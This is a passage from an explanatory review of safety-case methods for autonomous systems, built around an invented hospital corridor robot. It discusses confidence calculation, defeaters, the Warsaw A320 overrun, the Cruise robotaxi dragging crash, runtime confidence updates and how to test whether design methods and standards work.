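where *P* is the probability that the argument is right. Suppose the robot injures someone once in 10 million hours if the argument is right and once in 10,000 hours if it is wrong. With *P* at 90%, the overall rate is about once in 100,000 hours. Proving a risk a thousand times smaller would hardly change this, but raising *P* to 99% would improve it to about once in 900,000 hours.

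A proof can also make a test more informative by raising confidence in the system before the test begins. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no earlier opinion who sees *n* hours without failure has only a 1 in 11 chance of seeing another 10*n* hours without one. For an observer who was already 95% confident that the system had no critical faults, Bloomfield and Rushby put the probability of a further 10*n* hours without a critical failure at about 96%, even in the worst case.

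Nearly all of this comes from the initial 95%, because a system without critical faults has no critical failures however long it runs. A proof that a program meets its specification helps justify that figure but does not establish it alone.

### Twelve ways to calculate confidence

Several researchers have tried to calculate confidence for a whole safety case. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined 12 such techniques from 15 papers. Five used Bayesian networks, diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another. Six used theories of evidence that separate disbelief from uncertainty, and one used weighted averages.

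For each technique, Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce its inventors' own example and then altered the example to see whether the answer became absurd. Staying close to the original made it hard for the inventors to claim misuse. They reproduced ten of the examples and found counterexamples for nine of the twelve techniques. Bloomfield and Rushby overstate the result when they say that all twelve failed. Only two of the techniques had undergone any empirical assessment.

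In one counterexample, raising confidence that a hazard list was complete from 85% to 99.9% increased calculated confidence in the system's safety only from 89.5% to 90.0%. When confidence in the list's completeness fell to 0.01%, calculated confidence in safety was still 86.4%. In other examples, many strong subclaims outweighed one very weak one.

A counterexample shows that a technique can fail, but not how often it does. Graydon and Holloway conclude that the techniques need further validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system, and that worked examples can't provide it. Such validation would take controlled experiments or historical studies.

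Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend multiplying the confidence in each subclaim. In 2025 they stopped recommending this for general use, because the result is always very low for a large argument and takes little account of the argument's structure. They now choose a formula based on how the subclaims relate. The choice makes a large difference for three subclaims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%.

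| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and may depend on one another | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 55% |
| All are needed, and are independent | Product | 61% |
| Each covers an equal, separate part of the problem | Average | 85% |
| Each is an independent check on the same problem | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

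These formulas, and their rule that confidence in a side claim multiplies the result, give much more sensible figures for the hazard-list example: 76.5%, 89.9% and 0.009%. They also reply that reviewers should reject an argument with a very weak premise before calculating anything.

However, averaging is wrong for many safety claims. In one of their examples, one hazard accounts for 60% of the risk (with 90% confidence), another for 30% (95%) and everything else for 10% (80%). The weighted average confidence is 90.5%. But if the parent claim is that the system is safe in *all* these cases, confidence in it cannot exceed 80%, the lowest of the three. The average suits a different claim, that the system will cope with one case picked at random according to its share of the risk. Reviewers might well accept a premise with only 80% confidence, and the average would then hide that weakness.

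The 2025 report has worked examples but no experiment of the kind Graydon and Holloway asked for. It cites surveys in which few practitioners showed much enthusiasm for quantitative methods. The numbers seem most useful for comparing versions of one argument, such as whether another month of brake tests would help more than another month on the wards.

### Recording and answering doubts

A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two kinds. An undercutting defeater is a reason the support is inadequate, such as a detection trial that included nobody lying down. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a log of the robot failing to detect a child.

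The engineers might respond to a defeater by showing that it is mistaken, perhaps because an earlier trial did include people on the floor. They might change the robot or the argument, by fitting a sensor near floor level or by keeping the robot out of wards where patients often fall. Or they might accept the defeater as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby allow this only if the risk is negligible, or if it is minor and there are few others like it. For example, they say that ten minor warnings from a program that checks software might be acceptable, but not a hundred.

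Reviewers then ignore the accepted doubts when they judge the logic. One of these doubts may be that a step is missing a subclaim that nobody can identify, so a case that passes as deductive may still contain an inductive step that everyone has agreed to tolerate. That is reasonable if the doubt is small, but Assurance 2.0 doesn't define "small". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied the method to a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyber attacks, and the same problem arose. A defeater challenged the claim that monitoring would detect every novel attack within a day, and it was unclear whether anyone would fix the problem or accept it. The paper concludes that practitioners have to set their own thresholds.

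Authors are likely to miss defeaters in their own safety case, because people tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking a different team to write a countercase, which argues that the system is not safe. A countercase is easier to make, since one strong defeater is enough. Even so, Rushby worries most that a safety case written for a single product will have very few independent reviewers, and would rather build most cases from templates that many people have already criticised.

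Reviewers also need to record what they find. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, describe current practice as ad hoc and inconsistent, with little record of who raised a doubt or why somebody dismissed it. From 46 papers, some of them about neighbouring fields such as AI auditing, they derived 16 criteria for a good record and arranged them under six questions. A card for the corridor robot might look like this:

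| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | The detection trial does not show that the robot detects a person lying under a blanket. |
| Who? | An independent reviewer, after talking to a ward nurse. |
| When? | During review of version 3 of the safety case, before deployment. |
| Where? | The person detector, on every ward. |
| Why? | Everyone in the trial was walking, and running over a patient could cause serious injury. |
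| How? | Fit a low sensor and repeat the trial with covered dummies. Record any remaining risk, and review it if the sensor or the bedding changes. |

The last entry is probably the most valuable, because it tells a later engineer which changes would reopen the question.

Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two case studies from different fields and report that the cards exposed hidden assumptions and gaps in reasoning. They ran the case studies themselves, and they leave user studies and wider validation to future work. Their work shows that people who know the format can fill in the cards, but nobody has yet compared how many flaws two groups of reviewers find in the same flawed safety case, one group with cards and one without.

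## How can the proof hold and the robot still be unsafe?

Reviewers can check every deductive step in the corridor robot's safety case, answer every defeater, and still approve a robot that hits someone, because a proof guarantees its conclusion only if its premises are true. In the 2000 position paper, Harper explained this by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge that go into a safety-critical system.

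"Design science" is knowledge of how to express a design and turn it into a working system without adding errors. If engineers prove that a program matches its specification, the result holds permanently for that version of the program. "Natural science" is knowledge of how the machine and its surroundings behave. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Harper held that a theory of this kind is only a hypothesis that has survived its tests so far. A later test may refute even a theory derived from first principles, because its conclusion is still about the real world.

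A false theory can still be good enough if it is sufficiently accurate in the conditions where the robot relies on it. Harper gives the example of airliners, which rely on Newton's mechanics although Einstein's is more complete. Harper asked other safety engineers how many attempts at refutation a theory should survive before anyone depends on it, but did not offer an answer.

The corridor robot's braking figure of 2 m/s² is an empirical claim. On a freshly mopped floor, the wheels might grip only well enough to brake at 1 m/s².

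- Braking from 1.5 m/s takes 1.5 seconds instead of 0.75, and the robot covers 1.13 m instead of 0.56 m.
- An approaching person walks 2.72 m before the robot stops, instead of 1.52 m.
- With the 0.30 m the robot travels while reacting, the distance needed rises from 2.38 m to 4.15 m, which is beyond the 4 m range of its sensors.

A robot that follows its rule exactly starts to stop at 2.38 m. It hits the person about 0.8 seconds later at 0.87 m/s, even though the proof contains no mistake.

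### Slopes, bends and ice

The premise about braking is the obvious one to doubt. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines it for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the rules that give a car a provably safe following distance. Intel, which was running RSS in its test cars with Mobileye, paid for the work and employed Weast.

On a slope, a vehicle presses less firmly on the road and gravity pulls it downhill. If μ is the grip between tyre and road, θ the angle of the slope and *g* the acceleration of gravity, the best braking available downhill is

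*g*(μ cos θ − sin θ).

Suppose the corridor robot goes down a ramp that drops 1 m in every 12. If grip limits its braking, its maximum deceleration falls from 2 m/s² on a level floor to 1.18 m/s², and it needs 3.61 m to stop for an approaching person. On a wet ramp, it can slow at only 0.18 m/s² and would roll more than 6 m before stopping, not counting the distance an approaching person would cover. The robot can manage a dry ramp or a wet level floor at this speed or close to it, but not a wet ramp.

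Koopman and colleagues list many other ways for the braking figures to be wrong. A car in a tight bend uses some of its grip to turn and has less left for stopping. The car in front may brake harder than the rules assume because its owner fitted better tyres, or stop abruptly by hitting a fallen boulder. After snow, the car in front may be in a cleared track while the car behind is on the ice beside it. Conditions can also change halfway through a stop, so a correct measurement at the start may not be enough.

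Koopman and colleagues also found that the RSS formula had a hidden premise. It compares where the two cars stop, which works if the front car brakes at least as hard as the rear one. Suppose the rear car can brake at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4. Both are travelling at 20 m/s when the front car starts braking, and the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during its half-second response. The rear car would stop well short of where the front car stops, so the formula requires no gap. But during the response the rear car gains 0.75 m and ends up 3 m/s faster, and it gains another 1.13 m before braking brings its speed down to the front car's. Without an initial gap of about 1.9 m, the cars collide while both are still moving. Koopman and colleagues added a term for such cases. They came across the problem while modelling the formula with different braking values, which is a good reason to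 test a proved rule as well as read its proof.

### The Warsaw overrun

Harper used the Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993 to argue that a system's surroundings can cause a hazard even when its design has no flaw. The official *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) differs from Harper's account in ways that affect the argument.

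The crew had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. A weather front was crossing the airport, and the tower's wind data were out of date. The aircraft landed in heavy rain with a tailwind well over its 10-knot limit. The right main wheels touched down 770 m along the 2,800 m runway, and the left ones nine seconds later, at 1,525 m.

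During those nine seconds the pilots could not slow the aircraft properly. Its computers would open the spoilers only if both main legs carried weight, or if the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots. Reverse thrust needed weight on both legs. The pilots could not override the lock on either. The wheel brakes needed the wheels to be spinning fast enough, rather than weight on the legs as Harper had thought, and began to work about four seconds after the left wheels touched down. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died.

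The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, including the decision to continue a landing they could still have abandoned. It added that design features had limited the use of the brakes, and recommended that Airbus study an emergency override.

Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, modelled the landing using some estimated values and removed one factor at a time to calculate its effect. The aircraft would have stopped after 2,745 m without the delay in braking, or after 2,700 m without the excess airspeed, both within the 2,830 m that Leyman took as available. Leyman concluded that there was no point in singling out one cause. According to *The A320 Accident in Warsaw*, an overview from Bielefeld University, Leyman had been responsible for the A320's landing gear at British Aerospace, which gives the analysis's criticism of the braking logic some credibility.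 The logic worked at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed and Lufthansa allowed up to 20, which left a margin of 3 knots in winds that might reach 30 knots.

Spoilers destroy lift and so press the wheels onto the runway, which makes the danger of braking on unevenly loaded wheels, Harper's defence of the logic, a weak reason to keep them shut. Harper's own distinction is a better way to judge the logic. It was sound as design science, because it did what its specification required. But the specification included a theory of how to tell that an aircraft has landed, which was wrong for a fast landing on a flooded runway. The designers had provided two separate signs of landing for the spoilers, weight and wheel speed. Excess speed kept weight off the wheels, and according to Leyman's analysis the lightly loaded tyres then slid over the water without spinning up, so both signs failed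 together.

### A safe state that was not safe

Many safety arguments end with the robot entering a safe state, usually a stop. The driverless car industry calls this a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that this name overstates how safe the condition is. The term means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and there may be a safer alternative.

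On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. Cruise (2024) later filed an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent with a Californian regulator. It gives these times, counted from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

- 0 seconds: the car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and runs over her.
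- 1.78 seconds: it stops.
- 1.83 seconds: it sets off again to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath.
- 5.8 seconds: one wheel has turned differently from the others for long enough to make the car begin another stop.
- 8.8 seconds: it comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 m).

The car's software could respond to a collision by making an emergency stop or by stopping at the edge of the outermost lane. It misread this collision as a blow to the side, for which it was supposed to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error had mislabelled the lane's edge, so it looked for a better place to stop. According to Koopman, Exponent identified no hardware or software fault. The failed premise was that a car is safer at the edge of the road after a side collision. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, and the record kept by NHTSA, the American road safety regulator,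 describes the defect as pulling over when the car should have remained stationary.

Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car should stay still until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath, and should wait briefly for its remote operators. In this case they connected within five seconds, when the car was already moving. Waiting can also cause problems, and San Francisco had complained about stranded Cruise cars blocking streets and emergency crews. The corridor robot's designers would face the same choice if it bumped into a patient. Moving to the wall would let beds through, but the robot might drag the patient's drip line.

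### Losing sight of a person

The corridor robot's proof assumes that the robot detects everyone in view. The Cruise car detected the pedestrian and tracked her for more than half a minute. After the other car struck her, the Cruise car lost track of her two seconds before hitting her, and from then on recognised her only intermittently. When she was close to the car, its body hid much of her from the laser sensors. A side camera showed her legs throughout the dragging, but the software never identified them.

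The car braked because it detected "occupied space" ahead, without identifying what occupied it. It sent the braking command a quarter of a second before impact. Exponent calculated that a command 0.78 seconds before impact, when she had just landed in the lane, would have avoided contact. Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but would not have driven on afterwards.

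Better recognition alone would not have prevented the dragging, because after a collision the software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as it would a pedestrian. The critical error was misjudging the woman's position, which led the software to infer a side impact.

A rule that depends on distance therefore needs a correct position for each person at every moment. If the corridor robot and a person approach each other at a combined 3.1 m/s and the robot loses track of the person for half a second, the gap shrinks by 1.55 m in that time. A more cautious program would keep the person in its model and assume that they may have walked up to 1.6 m in any direction for each second since it last detected them.

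### Hazards nobody listed

Almost five seconds before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, its software's predictions for her and the other car were consistent with a collision between them. The software checked whether either would cross the Cruise car's path but not whether they might hit each other, so it had no basis for predicting that she would end up in the Cruise car's lane.

Koopman reports that Cruise staff called the need to track a pedestrian through such an event "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". They had little reason to think otherwise from road testing, since this was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles. But most drivers know that one collision can cause another, and a hazard analysis could have included that general hazard without anyone imagining this particular crash.

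A similar case for the corridor robot is a porter's bed knocking a patient sideways into the robot's path. The patient may move faster than 1.6 m/s and appear where the corridor had just been clear. If the hazard list covers only people who walk, the proof is still valid but doesn't apply to this patient.

### Narrower domains and wider margins

One remedy is to limit the safety case to a stated operating domain, such as dry floors. This makes the claim accurate, but somebody still has to keep the robot off wet floors. The domain can also become too small to be useful. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a car which had to avoid being surrounded by other vehicles would never leave the parking lot. Designers also need assumptions about how other people will behave. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the rules, states that ensuring future safety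 is impossible without assumptions about what other vehicles will do.

Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the operating domain into many smaller domains, each with its own limits and proof. They illustrate the benefit with following distances for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h). Braking is in multiples of *g*, and each distance is for the worst case in its range.

| Front car's braking | Rear car brakes at 0.6–1.0 *g* | Rear car brakes at 0.3–0.4 *g* | Rear car brakes at 0.05–0.1 *g* |
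|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.5 *g* | 8.8 m | 68.2 m | 663.5 m |
| 0.7–1.0 *g* | 40.5 m | 100.1 m | 695.3 m |
| Over 1 *g* | 72.4 m | 131.9 m | 727.2 m |

A single rule for all conditions would keep cars 727 m apart on a dry summer's day. With separate domains, a car can follow at about 40 m when the road is known to be dry. Similarly, the corridor robot with its 4 m view could travel at 1.45 m/s on a wet level floor but only 0.36 m/s on a wet ramp.

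The uncertainty is now about which domain the robot is in. Koopman and colleagues accept this, but think this uncertainty is easier to handle because a vehicle can use context. In near-freezing weather, for example, it can switch to its rules for ice before it reaches a bridge, even if it hasn't seen any ice. They leave the mathematics of switching to future work. The robot also has to switch early enough. If the corridor robot notices the wet patch only when its wheels are on it, the lower speed limit takes effect too late.

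Wider margins avoid the need to switch. Harper suggested using the proof to find how large a disturbance the design can tolerate, then using historical data to estimate how often a larger one occurs. At 1.5 m/s, if the corridor robot begins to stop as soon as someone comes into view at 4 m, the proof tolerates braking as weak as 1.05 m/s². The engineers could then measure how often braking on the ward floors is weaker than that, which would give the hospital a failure rate to judge. Declaring 1.05 m/s² to be the worst case would hide how often braking is weaker. Koopman and colleagues warn against such bounds when they are only probably true.

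Safety margins help only with quantities in the model. Extra braking distance, for example, would not have helped the pedestrian once she was under the car.

### Monitoring the premises

The robot can also check some premises as it runs. Koopman and colleagues suggest that a car could occasionally apply its brakes to see whether they still work as expected. The corridor robot could do this whenever it slows for a door, and lower its speed limit if the braking is weak. But the test would only cover the floor it has just crossed, and the next stretch may be wetter.

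A monitor relies on premises of its own. The A320's landing check was a monitor, and it failed in the conditions where the pilots most needed the brakes. Engineers must therefore ask whether the event that makes a premise of the proof false could also make the monitor fail. For instance, a camera that detects wet floors by their reflections might fail in a dark corridor at night, when the cleaners are at work.

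The check that eventually stopped the Cruise car compared the rotation of its wheels. It detected that the car was no longer moving normally, but not that a woman was trapped. Koopman notes that without this check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 m). A general check like this can catch hazards that nobody listed, though here it took about four seconds to respond.

### Updating confidence from operation

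Data from robots in service can also change how much confidence people should have in a claim. UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators for this. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, that is evidence against the claim.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, turn such indicators into numbers. Subjective logic describes an opinion about a claim by its belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After *r* observations in favour and *s* against:

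- belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

Their example is a neural network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before deployment, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.66%. This gives a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. They then use their judgement to increase the uncertainty, because the test data may not represent real roads well.

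The network then runs in a driving simulator. A frame counts as a violation if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Every ten frames, the method computes a new opinion from the violation count and uses it to update the claim. It first combines the new evidence with the old, which reduces uncertainty. It then moves some belief to disbelief, in proportion to the evidence of violations.

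The second step is a deliberate penalty. If two of ten frames are violations, and we ignore the uncertainty added by judgement, pooling the counts alone would lower belief only from 0.956 to 0.955, because ten frames are few compared with 2,440 cones. If the penalty moves a share of belief equal to the new disbelief, one sixth, belief falls to about 0.80, a drop that a safety manager would notice.

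In the simulations, belief in the claim dropped when violations occurred and then recovered slowly, while uncertainty fell as data accumulated. A run without violations strengthened belief, and a short night-time run left some uncertainty. Herd and colleagues graph these changes but do not test whether acting on them would prevent accidents.

Because of the penalty, belief also no longer estimates how often the network detects a cone. On the same assumptions, belief would need roughly 7,500 frames without a violation to return to 0.95 after those two bad frames. It works as an alarm but is not suitable for calculating risk.

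The indicator in the example is a poor match for its claim. The original evidence is a count of cones, but the new evidence is a count of frames. A network that missed four cones in every ten would never cause a violation, so confidence in it would rise, even though its detection rate had fallen from 96% to 60%. Frames with no cones in range count as successes too. If the corridor robot's person detector had an indicator like this, a night of driving along empty corridors would increase confidence in the detector. Designers could fix both faults by counting people instead of frames.

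Other limits are harder to remove. The simulator records where every cone is, but a hospital corridor has no such record, so a second sensor or a person would have to find what the detector missed. The method also assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, but a patient hidden behind a trolley may stay hidden for many groups in a row. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on accurate runtime data and assumes independence.

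An indicator can lower confidence only in a written claim. The Cruise car's software could not register that a person was underneath it, and there might have been no indicator for that situation. Without an indicator, people have to recognise the evidence and act on it. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. The company kept its fleet running, and its chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event". California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

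## What would show that a design method delivers safety?

An accident or a clean service record is evidence about one system. A hospital that buys a second robot, built by the same method for a different job, also wants to know whether the method makes that robot likely to be safe. A method claim is a claim that a design method gives some property to the systems built with it, and it needs evidence from more than one robot.

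### Three claims about a method

People who recommend a method can mean at least three different things. The table illustrates them for one method, deducing a robot's stopping rule from a proved formula.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guarantee.** Every system built by the method has the property. | Every robot with a deduced rule stops before it reaches a person. | A theorem that the method is sound, and evidence that each team used it correctly | One robot that hits someone although its makers used the method correctly and its premises held |
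| **Comparison.** Systems built by the method fail less often than others. | Robots with deduced rules hit fewer people than robots with rules tuned by trial and error. | Failure rates from many projects, with and without the method | Equal or higher failure rates with the method |
| **Detection.** The method exposes errors that other methods miss. | Engineers who deduce the rule notice that the robot must slow down at doorways, and engineers who tune it don't. | Controlled trials in which engineers look for errors | Engineers find the same errors without the method |

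None of these claims implies the others. A method might expose only errors that testing would have caught anyway, and so make no difference to the finished robots. A method with a sound theorem might do worse in practice than a less rigorous one if the proofs leave no time to look for hazards on the wards.

A guarantee is easy to refute in principle, but its supporters can blame any failure on the team misusing the method. That defence is fair only if somebody has defined correct use in advance. For Harper and Winfield's action tables, the definition would have to specify which cells an engineer must leave blank, because filling them all in can leave the robot moving back and forth past its charger forever.

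### What Harper and Winfield's evidence supports

Harper and Winfield had a theorem about single modules, a procedure for building them, and one simulated aircraft. The theorem could form part of a guarantee, but the procedure checks the theorem's conditions only at grid points. They also had no theorem about keeping away from hazards.

The simulation tested only whether the aircraft reached level flight, so it shows that the method can produce a working controller but not that the method yields safe controllers. It also did not compare the controller with one designed in another way.

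Harper and Winfield called the flights an "initial confirmation of the methodology", which is reasonable for liveness. They also concluded that the experiment validated their argument that engineers can specify and formally establish *safety* in Lyapunov terms, which goes beyond what they tested. They planned to demonstrate safety in new experiments and then move from simulations to physical robots. Those experiments would have been worthwhile, but a robot that avoids a hazard in a demonstration is evidence mainly about that robot. To support a claim about the method, other engineers would have to use it on other machines.

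### Trying to refute a method

In the 2000 position paper, Harper suggested that engineers might instead accept a theory of robot behaviour as dependable once it has "successfully resisted attempts at falsification". Harper accepted that engineers would still need failure rates, but treated these as separate from whether the theory is right.

The severity of the attempts matters more than their number. A thousand flights that start close to level are weak evidence, because almost any controller would pass. Harper and Winfield's method makes several predictions that could easily have turned out wrong:

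- Their theory of disturbances implies that a stable module tolerates any disturbance below some limit. Testers could calculate the limit, then look for a smaller gust that upsets the aircraft.
- The Diminishing Activity Principle implies that modules interfere with one another least when the least active has the highest priority. Testers could reverse the order and see whether the aircraft flies any worse.
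- The six-step procedure is supposed to work for designers in general. Testers could give it to engineers who had no part in inventing it, and let a rival team choose the starting conditions.

Harper did not say how much of this testing would be enough, so a developer could stop after a few gentle tests and call the theory dependable. Deduction also gets no special credit under this standard, because a team with a learned controller could predict that its robot will always stay at least half a metre from people and invite others to refute that. But testers can use a deduced controller's premises to decide what to test. If the proof assumes a dry floor and a prompt brake, they can start with a wet floor and a slow brake.

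### How many systems would it take?

Suppose 30 teams each build a robot by the same method, and all the robots turn out to be safe. If 10% of systems built this way were unsafe, the chance of 30 safe ones in a row would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. We could therefore be 95% confident only that no more than about 10% of such systems are unsafe. Lowering that limit to 1% would require 299 systems, all safe, and lowering it to 0.1% would require 2,995. Harper and Winfield reported only one success, which puts the limit at 95%.

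Someone also has to establish that each of the 30 robots really is safe. Ruling out a rate of one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 failure-free hours for each design, or 900,000 hours in total.

Comparing two methods takes even more projects. Suppose 10% of systems are unsafe when teams work in the usual way, and a new method halves this. A study would need about 435 projects with each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the standard 5% significance level. With only 30 projects each, a result of three unsafe systems with the usual method and none with the new one could be due to chance. If the new method made no difference, all three would fall in the usual-method group 12% of the time.

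### Better teams may choose stricter methods

Even a large comparison can be misleading. In the invented example below, careful teams produce unsafe systems 2% of the time and other teams 10% of the time, whichever method they use. The method therefore has no effect, but careful teams are more likely to choose the strict method.

| | Projects using the strict method | Projects not using it |
|---|---|---|
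| Careful teams | 80 | 20 |
| Other teams | 20 | 80 |
| Unsafe systems expected | 3.6 | 8.4 |

The strict method appears to cut the proportion of unsafe systems by more than half, although all of the difference comes from the teams.

Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, raise this problem for software standards. Software that conforms to a standard may be safe because the developers who conform tend to be careful. Several participants at a workshop they organised thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without their standards.

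The bias can also make a method look worse than it is. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, sets stricter requirements for software whose failure would do more harm. If the most dangerous projects are also the hardest, the strictest methods will appear to have the worst results.

The usual way to compare design methods is to assign them to teams at random. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, consider this unrealistic for whole projects, because one round of safety assurance is expensive and senior managers are unlikely to pay for two. Projects also differ too much for a handful of them to show whether a method works in general. A method that adds little to the software for an airliner's wheel brakes might add a lot to a system that taxis an aircraft without a pilot.

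### Do standards work?

The workshop took place in May 2014. In the fuller report on it, Graydon and Holloway (2015) argue that relying on a standard without knowing whether it works is an experiment, and that the experiment is unplanned if nobody collects the data to assess it. They found little compelling evidence that software safety standards work as a whole, and no agreement about what "work" means. The participants suggested that a standard might:

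- limit the uncertainty about how the software behaves or contributes to accidents;
- prevent or catch particular mistakes that are known to matter;
- make developers more competent, or keep incompetent ones out;
- give certifiers the power to refuse an unsafe system or demand a better one.

The last two could be true of a standard with poor technical content. For example, a rule that every robot must come with a stability proof might lower the accident rate by driving teams that can't do the mathematics out of the market, even if the proofs themselves didn't make robots safer.

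Researchers must also choose whether to study a standard's text, its use in real projects, or a "recipe", which is one particular combination of techniques that satisfies the standard. The text is easiest to obtain, but practice may differ from it. Project records show how practice differs, but companies may refuse to release them. Results about a recipe apply wherever someone uses the same recipe, but they leave out any benefit from having an outside certifier check the developers' work.

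One inexpensive option is to test something that must be true if the standard works, such as whether different assessors interpret a requirement in the same way. Workshop participants also proposed testing whether assessors have the education to judge a safety argument, and whether standards work better at their stricter levels. The same approach would suit Harper and Winfield's procedure. Two engineers could each build a table for the same robot and goal, and a third could check whether both tables satisfy the theorem. As Graydon and Holloway point out, such tests can reveal a problem but can't show that a standard is effective, because another necessary condition may not hold.

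### Do safety cases work?

The evidence about safety cases is also thin. In a report for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases in various fields and reviewed methods of evaluating them. Their later study, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), addressed effectiveness directly. According to Habli and colleagues, it relied entirely on what people reported in interviews and on published literature, which contained very little systematic research. The study extracted seven claims, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organise information better and offer an efficient route to certification.

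Other researchers have interviewed practitioners. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports in-depth interviews with nine people about the value they saw in safety cases. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 about how they judge confidence in a case, and found that the interviewees preferred review and other qualitative methods to calculation. Such interviews are useful for learning what engineers do and why, but engineers who have spent a year on a safety case may wrongly believe that it made the system safer.

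Habli and colleagues conclude that the evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. They work at York, where researchers developed much of the method, so they had no obvious reason to understate its success. They add that a safety case almost certainly has some effect, if only because it takes money from other safety work. The useful question is therefore whether that money would do more good elsewhere.

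Habli and colleagues want researchers to spell out how a safety case is supposed to help and then check each stage. Their example compares a structured argument, a hazard log and the documents that DO-178C requires. The structured argument might improve engineers' understanding of how software failures contribute to hazards, which researchers could study within months through surveys, interviews and observation. Better understanding might then reduce software-caused incidents over five years of operation. If the engineers understood no more than before, a later fall in incidents would probably have another cause. Habli and colleagues describe this study but did not carry it out, and they expect it to be expensive.

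The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British maritime patrol aircraft. In September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the most serious dangers. The people responsible had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. The review concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the loss.

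The Nimrod accident shows that having a safety case does not guarantee safety. It is not direct evidence about whether aircraft with safety cases crash less often than aircraft without them. The review's view that a better safety case would have worked is plausible, because an engineer could have found the danger in the design. But that is a judgement made with hindsight about one aircraft, and supporters of any method could offer a similar defence after a failure.

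The case also supports Nancy Leveson's objection that, because of confirmation bias, writing a safety case could do harm even if it cost nothing. Habli and colleagues consider this objection credible.

### Trials of hazard analysis

Detection claims are much easier to test, because researchers can give several groups the same system to analyse. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared three techniques:

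- **Fault tree analysis** starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it.
- **Failure modes and effects analysis** takes each component in turn, and asks how it could fail and what would follow.
- **Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)**, which Leveson developed, treats the system as a set of control loops and asks which commands could be dangerous, even if nothing has broken.

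The Cruise car's decision to pull over with a pedestrian underneath is the kind of hazard STPA is meant to expose.

The researchers randomly assigned 21 University of Stuttgart students to three groups of seven. The students analysed the software for a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning system. They all worked on paper so that differences between software tools would not affect the results. The students found the techniques about equally easy to understand and apply. STPA produced more distinct safety requirements for the software, but took beginners longer.

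This is evidence that the choice of technique changes what people find, but the trial measured success by counting requirements. A student could write 30 sensible requirements for the corridor robot and still omit the one about people stepping out of doorways. The trial also does not show how experienced engineers would perform.

Earlier experiments were also small. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe one that compared two kinds of fault tree, with seven academic staff and then eleven experts from industry. Two other experiments had 14 and 27 participants. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also mention a comparison in which Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes and found hazards that the standard aviation process had omitted. Leveson invented STPA, so someone with less at stake needs to repeat this case study.

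A better measure would be how many known hazards each group finds. Graydon and Holloway describe a similar design for code inspections, in which researchers plant defects in a program and count how many the inspectors find. Suppose engineers find on average 9 of 20 hazards planted in a design for the corridor robot, with a standard deviation of 3, and a new method raises the average to 12. A trial with about 17 engineers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, whereas the comparison of finished systems needed 435 projects in each group. However, researchers can plant only hazards they have thought of. They could partly avoid this problem by using old designs with hazards that nobody noticed until an accident.

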